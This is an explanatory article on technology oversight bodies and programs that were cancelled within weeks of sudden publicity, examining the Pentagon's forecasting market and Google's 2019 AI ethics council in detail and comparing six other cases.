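# How sudden publicity has cancelled technology oversight bodies and programs

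## What these cancellations are and how fast they happened

An oversight body is a board, office or institute that a government, company or university sets up to examine a technology, or the company that makes it, and to advise, test or report on it. Its sponsor is the organisation that created it and can end it. Since 2003, several sponsors have ended an oversight body, or a monitoring or research program with a related purpose, within days or weeks of the public first hearing about it. Google closed an outside council on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) nine days after announcing it. The US Department of Homeland Security suspended a board on disinformation after three weeks, before the board had met.

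In these cases, a few days of articles, petitions and posts were enough to bring about a cancellation, often before the body had produced anything that a critic or a supporter could read. This seems odd, because an oversight body exists to notice trouble with a technology early and speak up about it, and anyone who does that well should expect to annoy people. The cancellations were not inevitable, since some other sponsors came under similar attack and did not cancel.

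### Advisory and statutory bodies

An oversight body usually starts from a charter, the founding document that sets its membership, powers and duration, and its mandate, meaning what it may and may not do. For Google's council, the public version of the charter was a blog post, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). In it, Google named eight outside members, planned four meetings for that year and promised a report summarising the discussions. The members were to consider hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, but the post did not oblige Google to act on their advice.

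That made the council an advisory body, meaning nobody has to follow its recommendations. Such advice can have little effect in practice. For example, researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test whether AI-written comments could change people's minds on the discussion site Reddit. A faculty ethics committee advised them to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, but they did neither. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university explained that the committee's assessments are "not legally binding".

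A statutory body, by contrast, exists because a law created it, and its sponsor cannot abolish it alone, though the sponsor may still be able to remove its members. A body can be both statutory and advisory, because "advisory" means only that no one has to follow its advice. The US National Science Board, for example, advises Congress and the president and helps to set policy for the National Science Foundation. A statute has required the board to exist since the 1950s, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), but its members lost their seats in a round of firings in 2026.

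Bodies not created by law are much easier to end. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas closed the department's disinformation board by rescinding its charter, effective the same day, according to CNN's *DHS shuts down disinformation board months after its efforts were paused* (2022). Google announced the end of its council in a three-sentence note at the top of the original blog post.

### Which endings count

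A body or program is cancelled by publicity when it is ended, paused or abandoned within about a month of first getting wide attention in the media or a legislature, and that attention is a documented reason for the decision. The triggering story is the article, press conference, petition or post that first drew wide attention to the body or program.

The one-month limit is a convention, and a different limit would change the list slightly. A two-week limit would exclude the disinformation board and a climate experiment in California. The requirement for a documented reason matters more, because many programs end soon after somebody criticises them. Without a statement, a letter or an official's account, nobody can tell whether the criticism contributed.

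Two common kinds of ending fall outside this definition. One is slow defunding, of which the US Office of Technology Assessment is the best-known example. Congress created the office by a law of 1972 to advise its own committees on science and technology, and closed it in 1995 by withdrawing its money. Legislators argued about the cut for months, through the ordinary budget process, and both sides could point to two decades of published reports. This was a deliberate choice about a body whose work everyone could inspect, whatever one thinks of the choice. (It is also a caution about statutory bodies. Congress never repealed the law. The office has had no staff since 1995 because it has had no budget.)

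The other is the quiet corporate layoff, in which a company dissolves a safety or ethics team in a round of job cuts and reporters find out afterwards. The coverage cannot have caused the decision because it came later, though it may well embarrass the company.

### The cases

The table lists eight cases by date. Where a sponsor first paused the work and ended it later, both counts appear.

| Body or program | Sponsor | Triggering story | Decision | Days elapsed | Fits the definition? |
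|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon forecasting market | DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency | Two senators' press conference, 28 July 2003 | Ended 29 July 2003 | 1 | Yes |
| Study of newsrooms | US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Newspaper op-ed by an FCC commissioner, 10 February 2014 | Suspended 21 February, ended 28 February 2014 | 11, then 18 | Yes, though some concern came earlier |
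| Samaritans Radar, an alert service for worrying tweets | Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity | Its own launch, 29 October 2014 | Suspended 7 November 2014, closed 10 March 2015 | 9, then 132 | Yes |
| Google's AI ethics council | Google | Announcement, 26 March 2019, then a staff petition | Ended 4 April 2019 | 9 from the announcement | Yes |
| Disinformation Governance Board | US Department of Homeland Security | Launch, 27 April 2022, then a "Ministry of Truth" post | Paused 18 May, terminated 24 August 2022 | 21, then 119 | Yes, by the pause |
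| Sea-salt spraying test in Alameda, California | University of Washington | *New York Times* article, 2 April 2024 | On hold by 30 April, refused 5 June 2024 | 28 at most, then 64 | In part: the city stopped it, not the sponsor |
| Reddit persuasion experiment | University of Zurich | Forum moderators' post, 26 April 2025 | Publication dropped by 30 April 2025 | 4 at most | In part: the experiment was already over |
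| Director of the US AI testing center | US Department of Commerce | None known before the decision | Director removed 23 April 2026 | 4 days in post | In part: the center continued, and publicity is not shown to be the cause |

Only Google's council and the AI testing center are oversight bodies in the full sense. The disinformation board was meant to coordinate one department's work on false claims. The other five are programs: a market, an alert service, a survey and two experiments. They belong in the comparison because each stopped, or lost its results, soon after drawing sudden attention, but they are weaker evidence about AI oversight in particular.

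Several of the day counts depend on which event they start from. The Pentagon cancelled its market on a Tuesday, one day after Wyden and Dorgan denounced it in *Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan Hold News Conference* (2003). But the program had never been secret. The senators were reading from DARPA's own website, and the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee insisted in CNN's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003) that nobody had tried to hide it. The one-day count starts when the program became widely known, some time after it became public.

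Google cancelled its council nine days after announcing it, but the attack on the council took shape later. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported on 1 April that almost a thousand Google staff, academics and others in the industry had signed a letter against the council's makeup, and Google cancelled it three days later. Counting from the attack also shortens the disinformation board's timeline, though by less. The chronology in Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation* (2022) puts the "Ministry of Truth" post two days after the launch, which leaves nineteen days until the pause. The start is hardest to date for the FCC study. Anxiety about it had been around for a while, according to Reason's *Why Would the Federal Communications Commission Ask Newsrooms About Their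 Story Selection*, but the furor dates from a 10 February op-ed by Ajit Pai, one of the agency's own commissioners.

In the four cases that began with a pause, the halted work never resumed. *Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai on the Suspension* (Pai, 2014) welcomed the suspension of the FCC study on 21 February, and a week later the FCC's *Statement on Critical Information Needs Study* (2014) announced that the study would not go forward at all. Samaritans, Homeland Security and the city of Alameda also halted their programs first. Four cases is a small sample, and a program that stops for a fortnight and then quietly restarts is easy to miss. Even so, the formal ending can come months after the decision that mattered, when few people are still watching.

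The evidence that publicity was a reason varies in strength. Samaritans was the most direct, saying on its website that it suspended the service after "negative feedback and advice". In *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), DARPA's director mentioned "recent concerns surrounding the program" but put technical and market difficulties first. The agency already knew of those difficulties, so they do not explain why it acted on that Tuesday. Wheeler (2014), then the FCC's chairman, wrote to members of the House that he agreed with their objections to one part of the study and had decided "upon further reflection" to stop all of it.

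The evidence about the disinformation board is second-hand but specific. *New ‘disinformation’ board paused amid free-speech questions* (Merchant and Seitz, 2022) cites two unnamed officials who said Mayorkas acted after the negative reaction and because of growing worry that the board was hindering the department's other work on disinformation. Google admitted only that its council could not function as intended "in the current environment", and reporters, including those at Time, connected this with the outcry over the council's members. None of these statements is neutral, because a sponsor that has just given way may prefer to cite technical problems or may want its critics to know that it listened.

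The three partial cases are weaker for different reasons. In Alameda, researchers sprayed salt water from the deck of a museum ship to study how the particles spread, as part of a program on brightening clouds to cool the climate. The city learned of this from the news and ordered a halt, saying the spraying violated its lease with the ship, according to City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* (2024). The city was therefore acting as a landlord, and the university complied. The date is also uncertain, because Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* puts the city's request in early May, but Freeman's *City Puts Climate Cooling Research Project Aboard USS Hornet on Pause* (2024) reported the shutdown on 30 April. Either date falls roughly within the month.

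In the Zurich case, the experiment was already over when it became public, and the publicity ended the paper about it. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, dates the experiment from November 2024 to March 2025, and the forum's moderators told their users about it only in late April. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reported that a university spokeswoman confirmed the decision not to publish to the *Washington Post* the following Wednesday. The university has maintained that the researchers chose this of their own accord.

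The AI testing center fits least well. Called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April 2026, it evaluated advanced AI models for the US government. Its new director, Collin Burns, had previously worked at Anthropic, an AI company then in a bitter dispute with the Trump administration. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* account that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), from the same Thursday, gives a milder account in which Burns was still onboarding and the Commerce Department chose somebody else.

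In neither version did a public outcry come first. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats the *Post*'s explanation that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. The center continued, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists it under that longer name. It is taking public comments on a draft guide to evaluation until February 2027. The case is included here because it directly concerns AI oversight and happened very quickly, but it is a removal rather than a cancellation by publicity.

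### From the first story to the aftermath

These cancellations follow much the same steps. First, somebody with an audience brings the body to wide notice. A short description then takes hold, such as "betting parlor" for the Pentagon market, and most people who hear of the body hear of it in those words. Few people defend a new body because few know it well, and the sponsor may keep even those quiet, as Homeland Security did when officials advised the disinformation board's director not to answer her critics. The sponsor then weighs a few more weeks of bad publicity against the value of a body that has usually done nothing yet. After the cancellation, the underlying work moves elsewhere, shrinks or stops. The FCC, for example, paid $355,387 for a study it never completed.

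The table cannot by itself show why these bodies and programs ended, because it includes only cases that ended. Suppose, purely for illustration, that critics attack forty oversight bodies, eight of them close, and all eight had launched with almost no warning to the people affected. If the thirty-two survivors launched just as silently, silence cannot explain why some bodies closed and others survived. If only four of the survivors launched silently, then eight of the twelve silent launches ended in closure and none of the twenty-eight open ones did, which would be striking. Distinguishing between these scenarios requires information about the survivors.

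The same problem affects speed, because a definition with a one-month limit includes only fast cancellations. The table is therefore not evidence that oversight bodies under attack are usually cancelled quickly, or usually cancelled at all. Dramatic endings also attract more reporting than cases where a sponsor waits for the story to pass. The individual cases can show the sequence of events, including who knew what on which day, who had the power to decide, and what reasons they gave. Identifying a cause also requires comparing these cases with bodies that faced similar attacks and kept working.

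## How a description of a Pentagon forecasting market ended it in one day

The Pentagon dropped its forecasting market a day after two senators accused it of planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, has called the charge false. Part of it was false, but the senators had taken most of it from the Pentagon's own documents.

### What the market was for

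In a prediction market, people bet on events by trading yes-or-no contracts, and the prices give a running estimate of how likely each event is. The Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson* gives a similar definition. A contract might pay $1 if a government falls this year and nothing if it survives. Someone who puts the chance at 30% will buy at 20 cents or sell at 40. Once enough people trade on what they know, the price should settle near the chance they collectively give the event.

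DARPA asked for research on such markets in May 2001, four months before the attacks of 11 September. The agency had heard that they worked elsewhere and wanted to test them on its own problems. Two small firms won grants. One of them, Net Exchange, brought in Hanson and David Porter, both then at George Mason University. It later added the Economist Intelligence Unit to judge what had happened in each country. Net Exchange named its project the Policy Analysis Market, and DARPA called the wider program FutureMAP. Most of the inside story comes from Hanson's article *The Policy Analysis Market* (Hanson, 2007), published in the journal *Innovations* with "a thwarted experiment" in its subtitle. Hanson was defending his own project, so it helps that other people left records of the same two days.

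The plan covered eight countries: Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. For each quarter, traders would forecast each country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, as well as US military activity and financial involvement there. The designers also included broader measures, such as US economic output, world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism, and left room for a few other items they had not yet chosen. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, explains that contracts on specific events, such as US recognition of Palestine, would come later, as situations arose.

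What the designers cared about most was combinations. A 35% chance that Jordan's monarchy will fall is of limited use to somebody deciding on a war in Iraq, who needs to know how the war would change that chance. Looney reproduces an example from the market's website, with invented prices for contracts that each pay $1:

| | Iraqi regime survives a month of war | Iraqi regime does not survive it | Total |
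|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy stands | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Dividing a cell by its column total gives a conditional forecast. If the Iraqi regime holds out for a month, the chance that Jordan's monarchy falls is 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. If it does not, the chance is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%. A planner could conclude that a slow war would be far more dangerous for Jordan than a quick one, which no single price would show.

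Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 joint outcomes and forty have about a trillion, so most combinations would never attract a buyer and a seller at the same time. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson counts as a serious failure. The team then turned to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price on any combination and adjusts it after each trade. In laboratory tests, six traders had five minutes to set 255 independent prices, the number needed to cover eight yes-or-no questions and all their combinations. A combinatorial market maker produced the most accurate prices of the mechanisms tested.

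Such a market maker loses money on average to people who know more than it does, so it needs a subsidy. The team had set aside $50,000 for this and therefore limited individual bets to a few tens of dollars. By late July 2003, the team planned to start the market on 1 September with a hundred testers, each given $100 by the project, and to open it to the public from January. The website gave different dates and much larger numbers. According to The Washington Times (2003), the office would start signing up 1,000 traders that Friday, open trading on 1 October and have room for at least 10,000 by January.

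### Monday and Tuesday

Senator Ron Wyden came across the market while trying to stop Total Information Awareness, a DARPA plan to search huge databases of purchases, travel bookings and official records for signs of terrorist planning. He had been fighting the plan for months. The same office ran both programs, under John Poindexter, a retired admiral whose conviction for lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair had been overturned. In February 2003 Wyden sponsored an amendment that restricted the data-mining plan and required a report on it within 90 days (Mark, 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*). The report DARPA delivered on 20 May included a passage on FutureMAP.

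Wyden wrote to ask for more detail, including on the market, and told reporters in July that he had received no answer. He and Senator Byron Dorgan then spent a couple of weeks going through the market's website. The House's defense spending bill funded Poindexter's office, the Senate's did not, and negotiators from the two chambers would soon have to choose. Wyden openly wanted to close the whole office, and an absurd-sounding program helped his case.

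The market had already had some press. *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market* lists a television interview about "war futures" on 14 March and a front-page article in the *Chicago Tribune* on 17 March, with "betting pools" in the headline. Nothing much followed, so the idea of betting on world events was not enough by itself to cause a scandal. By July, two senators and a notorious admiral were also involved, and a web page mentioned an assassination.

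The sources disagree about when on Monday 28 July the senators spoke. Dorgan told the Senate later that day, in *DARPA and the Futures Market* (Dorgan, 2003), that the press conference had been in the morning, while Mark puts it in the afternoon. The senators also sent Poindexter a letter demanding that he stop. Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003) opens with the observation that the two senators did not really know what the project was but knew they disliked it. A DARPA spokesman told the newspaper that the agency was still working on its reply. Dorgan said the next day that the Pentagon had taken the page off its website within a couple of hours (Federal Document Clearing House, *U.S. Senator Ron Wyden Holds News Conference Following Closed Policy Luncheon*, 2003). ABC's evening news reported the story at 6:30.

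On Tuesday morning Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, learned of the market from the newspaper on his way to a Senate hearing about Iraq, The Washington Times reported. The hearing opened at 9:33, according to the record in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Iraq* (2003). Elsewhere in the building Bill Frist, the Republican leader of the Senate, was asking two committee chairmen to make sure the market got no money, so the administration's own party had joined the critics. One of the chairmen, John Warner, told a separate hearing that he had been in touch with the program's director and that the Pentagon had agreed to stop. Both Warner and Wolfowitz had announced the end of the market by late morning, the Sun Journal reported.

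*Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market*, a long list of articles and broadcasts, helps to establish when the cancellation was announced. It includes a Dow Jones headline from 11:26 Washington time about Warner's announcement and a Reuters headline from 12:19 naming Wolfowitz. The whole affair took about a day if Dorgan is right about Monday morning, and less than a day if Mark is right. Either way, one of the two men who announced the decision had known about the program for only a few hours.

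Hanson has written that in this interval nobody from Congress asked the team whether the accusations were correct, or whether it could cut the offending parts. He has also written that DARPA said nothing, but the agency did issue a statement on Monday. The Los Angeles Times' *Trading on the Future of Terror* (2003) printed much of it, though the newspaper could not reach Poindexter or other senior officials. The statement was a poor defense. DARPA praised futures markets in general as an efficient way to collect scattered information and cited their success in predicting elections. In the parts that newspapers printed, the agency did not deny that people would bet on attacks or mention how small the bets would be.

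The statement also listed two main uncertainties about the project: whether people would keep trading once the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks, and whether adversaries could manipulate the market. On Tuesday, DARPA cited these technical difficulties, in almost the same words, as grounds for cancelling the project.

Most of the press criticism came too late to have influenced the cancellation. The coverage list, which leaves out articles that mention Hanson, has sixteen daily print items dated 29 July, a little over fifty dated 30 July and nearly forty dated 31 July. At least three of the sixteen already report the cancellation, and only one is labelled "editorial". *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004) says that newspapers denounced the market on 29 July and the government cancelled it later that day. The list suggests a slightly different sequence,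 in which that morning's papers mostly carried news reports quoting senators' criticism, and the editorials followed after the program was cancelled.

### How accurate the senators were

The items that caused most of the outrage were the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, a missile attack by North Korea and the overthrow of the king of Jordan. Charles Polk, Net Exchange's president, had built the website and put the Arafat and North Korea items in the faint background of a sample screen as colourful examples. North Korea was not among the eight countries, and Looney notes that assassinations were not on the official list of likely markets.

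But the Defense Department itself had used contracts on attacks to explain FutureMAP in its May report to Congress. Its example was a pair of contracts on a biological weapons attack on Israel, one paying $1 if the attack took place and the other paying $1 if it did not. Senators Wyden and Dorgan said several times that they were relying on the website and did not have the details. Anyone who had read only the report and the website would have formed roughly the same picture of the project as they did.

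Dorgan added on Tuesday that people could have bet on how many American soldiers would die. This was broadly right, since the market was planned to cover US military casualties. Armies routinely forecast their own losses, and the designers presumably saw nothing strange in including them, but such forecasts look different when strangers can win money on them.

The senators' claim that terrorists could use the market to fund themselves was weaker. At five cents a contract, $50 would buy 1,000 contracts, which would pay out $1,000 if the event happened. In practice the payout would be smaller, because the buying would push up the price, and al-Qaeda had easier ways to raise that much money. Wyden also assured reporters that losers would fund winners and that the government would pay nobody. Some of the winnings would in fact have come out of the $50,000 subsidy, so his mistake made the project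 sound better than it was.

Wyden told reporters that DARPA might say it had meant to limit the market to experts, but that no such limit appeared on the website. A prompt reply from DARPA to that effect, with the figures for testers and stakes, might have changed some of Tuesday's coverage. It might also have made no difference, because Wyden's central objection was that betting on terrorism is wrong, and he thought any academic discussion of whether markets can predict the future missed that point.

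### Why the description stuck

Defenders of the market appeared a day or two late, and several of them accepted the critics' description of it. Reason's *Betting On Terror*, published on 30 July, argued in its subtitle that futures markets "in terror and assassinations" were a good idea. *Wired News* ran "The Case for Terrorism Futures" the same day, and the *New York Times* ran the economist Hal Varian's column, "A Good Idea With Bad Press", on 31 July. By then the debate was about whether betting on terror was a good idea, and it was quite hard to find anyone explaining that the market was mainly about things like growth and political stability.

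Hanson later tried to measure whether better-informed journalists viewed the market more favourably. According to Econlib (2005), independent raters scored 396 pieces of coverage for favourability on a seven-point scale. Hanson then compared the scores with six signs that an article was well informed: it mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge, it appeared longer after the controversy, it was longer, it was news rather than opinion, its publication was more prestigious, and its publication came out less often. All six were associated with a more favourable impression. The abstract, reprinted in the blog post *terrorism futures*, adds that a regression combining the six predicts a solidly favourable impression from a 2,000-word news article that mentioned someone with firsthand knowledge and appeared in a prestigious monthly a hundred days after the controversy.

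Hanson concludes that the informed side favoured the market and that policy followed the uninformed side. That conclusion may be too strong for this evidence, because the six signs of knowledge also measure other things.

The insiders quoted in articles had worked on the project, and long magazine pieces tend to come from writers who think an idea deserves the space. Bob Knaus, a commenter on the Econlib post, suggested another explanation for the effect of time, that a rationale for a bad idea takes a while to develop. Whoever was right, the earliest coverage was the most hostile, and the Pentagon made its decision on the first morning of that coverage.

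Psychologists had already studied the kind of reaction Wyden expressed. In 2000 Philip Tetlock and four colleagues published *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, a set of experiments on what they called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs something people hold sacred, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a transplant to save a young boy or spend the $1 million on the hospital's other needs. Some read that the administrator decided quickly, others that the decision took a long time. Participants disapproved of an administrator who chose the money, but they also thought less of one who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two children's lives, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide.

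Some of this fits July 2003 well. Dorgan wanted to know who had thought the market up and wanted that person off the public payroll, so cancelling the program was not enough. The finding about hesitation also suggests why an official might avoid saying "let us look into it first", since that can sound like weighing the matter up. (What sponsors stand to gain and lose by waiting is a larger question, and it comes up again with the other cases.)

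The fit is also imperfect in other ways. The market offered money for correct forecasts, some of them about deaths, rather than trading anybody's life for money, and life insurers have long done something similar without causing outrage. The senators also complained about cost, terrorists profiting and neglect of ordinary intelligence work, objections a person can hold without feeling that a taboo is at stake. Wyden also had a budget to fight over, unlike the participants in the experiments.

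### Objections that did not depend on the label

Some critics raised problems that a better description would not have solved. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, argued in the *Los Angeles Times* on 31 July that an anonymous market with few traders would be open to manipulation and could produce false alarm or false reassurance. DARPA had listed the same worry on Monday. The Net Exchange team had been running laboratory experiments on manipulation from the start, and Hanson, Porter and Ryan Oprea later published results in which traders with a reason to distort the price did not make it less accurate, because other traders allowed for them. These results are encouraging but limited, since a foreign intelligence service has more patience and money than a student in a laboratory. The limit on bets would have constrained such a service too.

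Stiglitz also complained that terrorism futures would let a wealthy elite insure itself against attacks and leave everyone else exposed. Looney answers that the sums at stake were far too small for that and that the rich can already buy insurance.

Looney finds that many of the other objections concern contracts that the market would probably never have offered. But he thinks DARPA oversold the plan by relying on the theory of efficient markets, which holds that prices quickly reflect all available information. In one of his examples, investors singled out Morton Thiokol, which had made the faulty part in the space shuttle *Challenger*, months before the official inquiry into the 1986 disaster did. But after the shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, shares in the company that then owned Thiokol fell furthest, by more than 11%, while investigators' attention turned to a part from a different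 company. Traders may have just remembered the previous accident. Looney concludes that the market would have worked best on broad questions about politics and economics, and worst on the urgent threats that the Pentagon most wanted to foresee.

Daniel Davies doubted that there was a working market to cancel. In *Hayekian markets reconsidered* (Daniel, 2003), a blog post from the week after the cancellation, Davies pointed out that the website had five static pages, although trading was supposedly two months away. He repeated the point in the comments on the Econlib post and listed what a betting exchange needs before it opens, such as a guarantor, clearing arrangements, tax status, rules on who may join and a way to settle disputes. Hanson replied that the team had tested prototype software and made a lot of progress on many of these issues, but he refused to dig out documents to prove it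 eighteen months after the event.

Neither of them could settle in a comment thread whether the market was ready. The items on Davies's list mattered most for the public opening planned for January, when thousands of strangers would deposit their own money. A test with a hundred people trading with the project's money needed far fewer of them. The market was probably close to ready for its test but well short of ready for the public.

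Davies's deeper objection was that a market in terrorism would contain only speculators, so its prices would mean little. A grain market works, on his account, because farmers need to sell in advance, bakers need to buy, and both know the trade from the inside. Speculators only make it easier for them to find each other. Nobody except a terrorist, he argued, has a natural reason to bet on more terrorism. He admitted in the comments that he had trouble fitting the University of Iowa's small academic markets for forecasting elections into this theory, if they were as accurate as their organisers claimed. He also doubted that anybody could act on a price. If the contract on a Saudi crisis suddenly rose, he thought, the CIA would do more analysis, which it would have been doing anyway. The conditional forecasts partly answered this objection, because they applied directly to a choice between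 policies, but few people were discussing them that week.

### What became of the office and the idea

After Tuesday, the senators kept up their campaign. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003) presents the cancellation as a step toward shutting down all of Total Information Awareness, by then given the milder name Terrorism Information Awareness. At that day's press conference, Wyden said it covered more than ten programs, including a face-recognition project that DARPA would test on databases of at least a million people. He had asked in June how the office would protect privacy and was still waiting for a reply.

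Poindexter's resignation became public on 31 July. Two weeks later, his departure was set for 29 August, but Wyden still wanted to "close the Poindexter umbrella" (OODA Loop, 2003), and Dorgan said Poindexter had never been the issue. In September the House accepted the Senate's position and agreed to cut off most of the office's funding, according to *House Agrees to DARPA Cuts*.

Before the press conference, the Senate had already voted to defund the whole office that ran the market, over privacy and for reasons that had little to do with the market. Even if the senators had never looked at the website, the market might well have lost its funding two months later with everything else. The uproar in July may also have helped the Senate win the argument in September, but the negotiation records that would show how much are not public. The safest claim is that the description determined when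 and how the market ended.

The blogger who reported the September cuts guessed, apparently correctly, that some of the surveillance work would move to the classified side of the budget. The final spending law made an exception for counterterrorism tools aimed at foreign intelligence and left the details to a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two central parts of the program had moved, under new names, to a research office at the National Security Agency: the prototype system that tied the various tools together, and a project to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks. By Harris's account, the research on protecting privacy did not move with them. If that is right, the outcome was strange for critics concerned mainly with privacy, because the analysis continued where fewer people could see it and the work on restraining it stopped.

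Crowd forecasting returned under another name in 2011, when IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, began a four-year tournament. University teams recruited volunteers to estimate the chances of hundreds of world events. Some questions were about whether particular leaders would stay in power, similar to the question about the king of Jordan. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was co-led by Tetlock, the psychologist who had studied taboo trade-offs. It did so well that IARPA dropped the competing teams after two years.

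The tournament is also relevant to Davies's theory because its volunteers had no grain to sell and still produced useful forecasts. However, they were not betting their own money. The organisers scored their accuracy and gave them a modest reward for taking part, so nobody could describe them as profiting from a coup. Hanson was on a rival team from George Mason University that built a market where people could trade on combinations of events, using points instead of dollars.

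## How a dispute over members ended Google's AI ethics council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council ended over who was on it, whereas the senators who attacked the Pentagon's market objected to what it would do. Nearly 2,500 employees asked Google to remove one of the council's eight members, and the company responded by closing the whole council a few weeks before its first meeting.

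### Why Google wanted outside advisers

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned. Managers resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Google also published AI principles that June, including a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

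Somebody still has to decide whether a particular product, such as a face-recognition service, is consistent with principles like these. According to Time, Google wanted the council to help put the principles into practice. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* adds that the company hoped to avoid another backlash like the one over Maven by having outsiders ask early on whether uses of its technology, such as improving military drones, were acceptable.

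Google also had to consider conservatives. The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation* reported that technology companies were under pressure from both parties in Congress, and that Google had long courted conservative groups, including through a major sponsorship of CPAC, their annual conference, in 2018.

Six of the eight people Google named drew little protest: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, the language-technology researcher De Kai, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the retired diplomat William Burns. The other two were Dyan Gibbens, who ran the drone company Trumbull, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

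### From the announcement to the closure

Google announced the council on Tuesday 26 March 2019 at a conference in San Francisco, and objections followed almost immediately. Some were about Gibbens, who headed a drone company with defense customers. Employees who had recently forced Google out of a drone contract objected to her advising the company on ethics. Their complaint was about her business rather than her opinions, much as the later trouble over Collin Burns at the US AI testing center was about a former employer.

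James made people far angrier. She had recently tweeted that powerful nations were pushing a radical redefinition of sex. Heritage had hosted a panel of anti-transgender activists and lobbied against a Democratic proposal to protect LGBTQ people from discrimination. It also opposed regulating carbon emissions and took a hard line on immigration. On Google's internal message boards, employees called James intolerant and her appointment negligent or malicious.

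At about the same time, President Trump tweeted that he had met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and discussed "political fairness" with him. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have designed the council partly to appease its critics on the right. Google did not confirm this, but the tweet made it easy to believe.

Acquisti withdrew on Saturday 30 March, tweeting that the council was not "the right forum" for him to work on fairness and inclusion. He declined to say more, so it is only a reasonable guess that James's membership influenced his decision.

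On Monday a group calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia and Hate published a petition to remove James from the council. The group wrote that Google's version of ethics "values proximity to power over the wellbeing of trans people" and other vulnerable groups. By 5:30 that afternoon, Eastern time, 855 employees had signed, and by the end of Tuesday more than 1,600 had. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) attributes the letter to 2,476 employees, roughly one in forty of those then working for Alphabet, Google's parent company. More than 300 people from outside the company also signed.

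The members who stayed gave Google little support. Floridi wrote on Wednesday that he had personally recommended removing James. The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) reports that he had not known in advance who the other members would be, and that he thought Google had misjudged what representation meant. He still planned to stay to support "the voice of reason and knowledge", and would consider resigning only if he failed to make a difference.

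Bryson also meant to stay. She told The Register that bullying and shunning were not solutions and that she would have tried to change James's mind in meetings. She had also said of her fellow members, "believe it or not, I know worse about one of the other people".

Google told Vox on Thursday 4 April that it had cancelled the council, Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Bryson tweeted that people had warned her Google would abandon the council, and that she had not believed them. When Business Insider asked Google about her complaint that it had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves", a spokesman replied with the statement the company had already issued.

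### Why a quarrel about one member was fatal

The petitioners had asked Google to remove one member. Google has never explained why it closed the whole council instead, so any account of its reasons is partly inference. But four features of the council made closing it the easy choice.

Google had not published any method for choosing members. The council's founding document (Google, 2019) contained a short paragraph on its purpose and eight biographies. James's biography covers her government posts, Heritage's principles and her family, but not technology, so readers had to guess what she would contribute and could infer one answer from the Trump meeting. According to a passage of the petition reproduced by Boing Boing (2019), the person who took credit for appointing her had said inside the company that she was there for "diversity of thought", which the petitioners called a "weaponization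 of the language of diversity".

Google had criteria for choosing the council's members. Bryson asked about them after the cancellation and published the answer. The company had looked for people who knew things it did not, differed widely from one another, and would speak bluntly whatever the consequences, but could also listen and change their minds. If Google had published this list on 26 March, the council's defenders could have cited it. The list would probably not have satisfied the petitioners, since nothing on it explains why James's views on transgender people were acceptable in an adviser on AI.

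The council also had no rule for replacing members. Google's executives could have kept James despite the growing petition and a colleague's call for her to go. They could have removed her, but only by deciding, without an agreed standard, that her opinions disqualified her. The Verge had predicted on Tuesday that backing down might infuriate conservatives.

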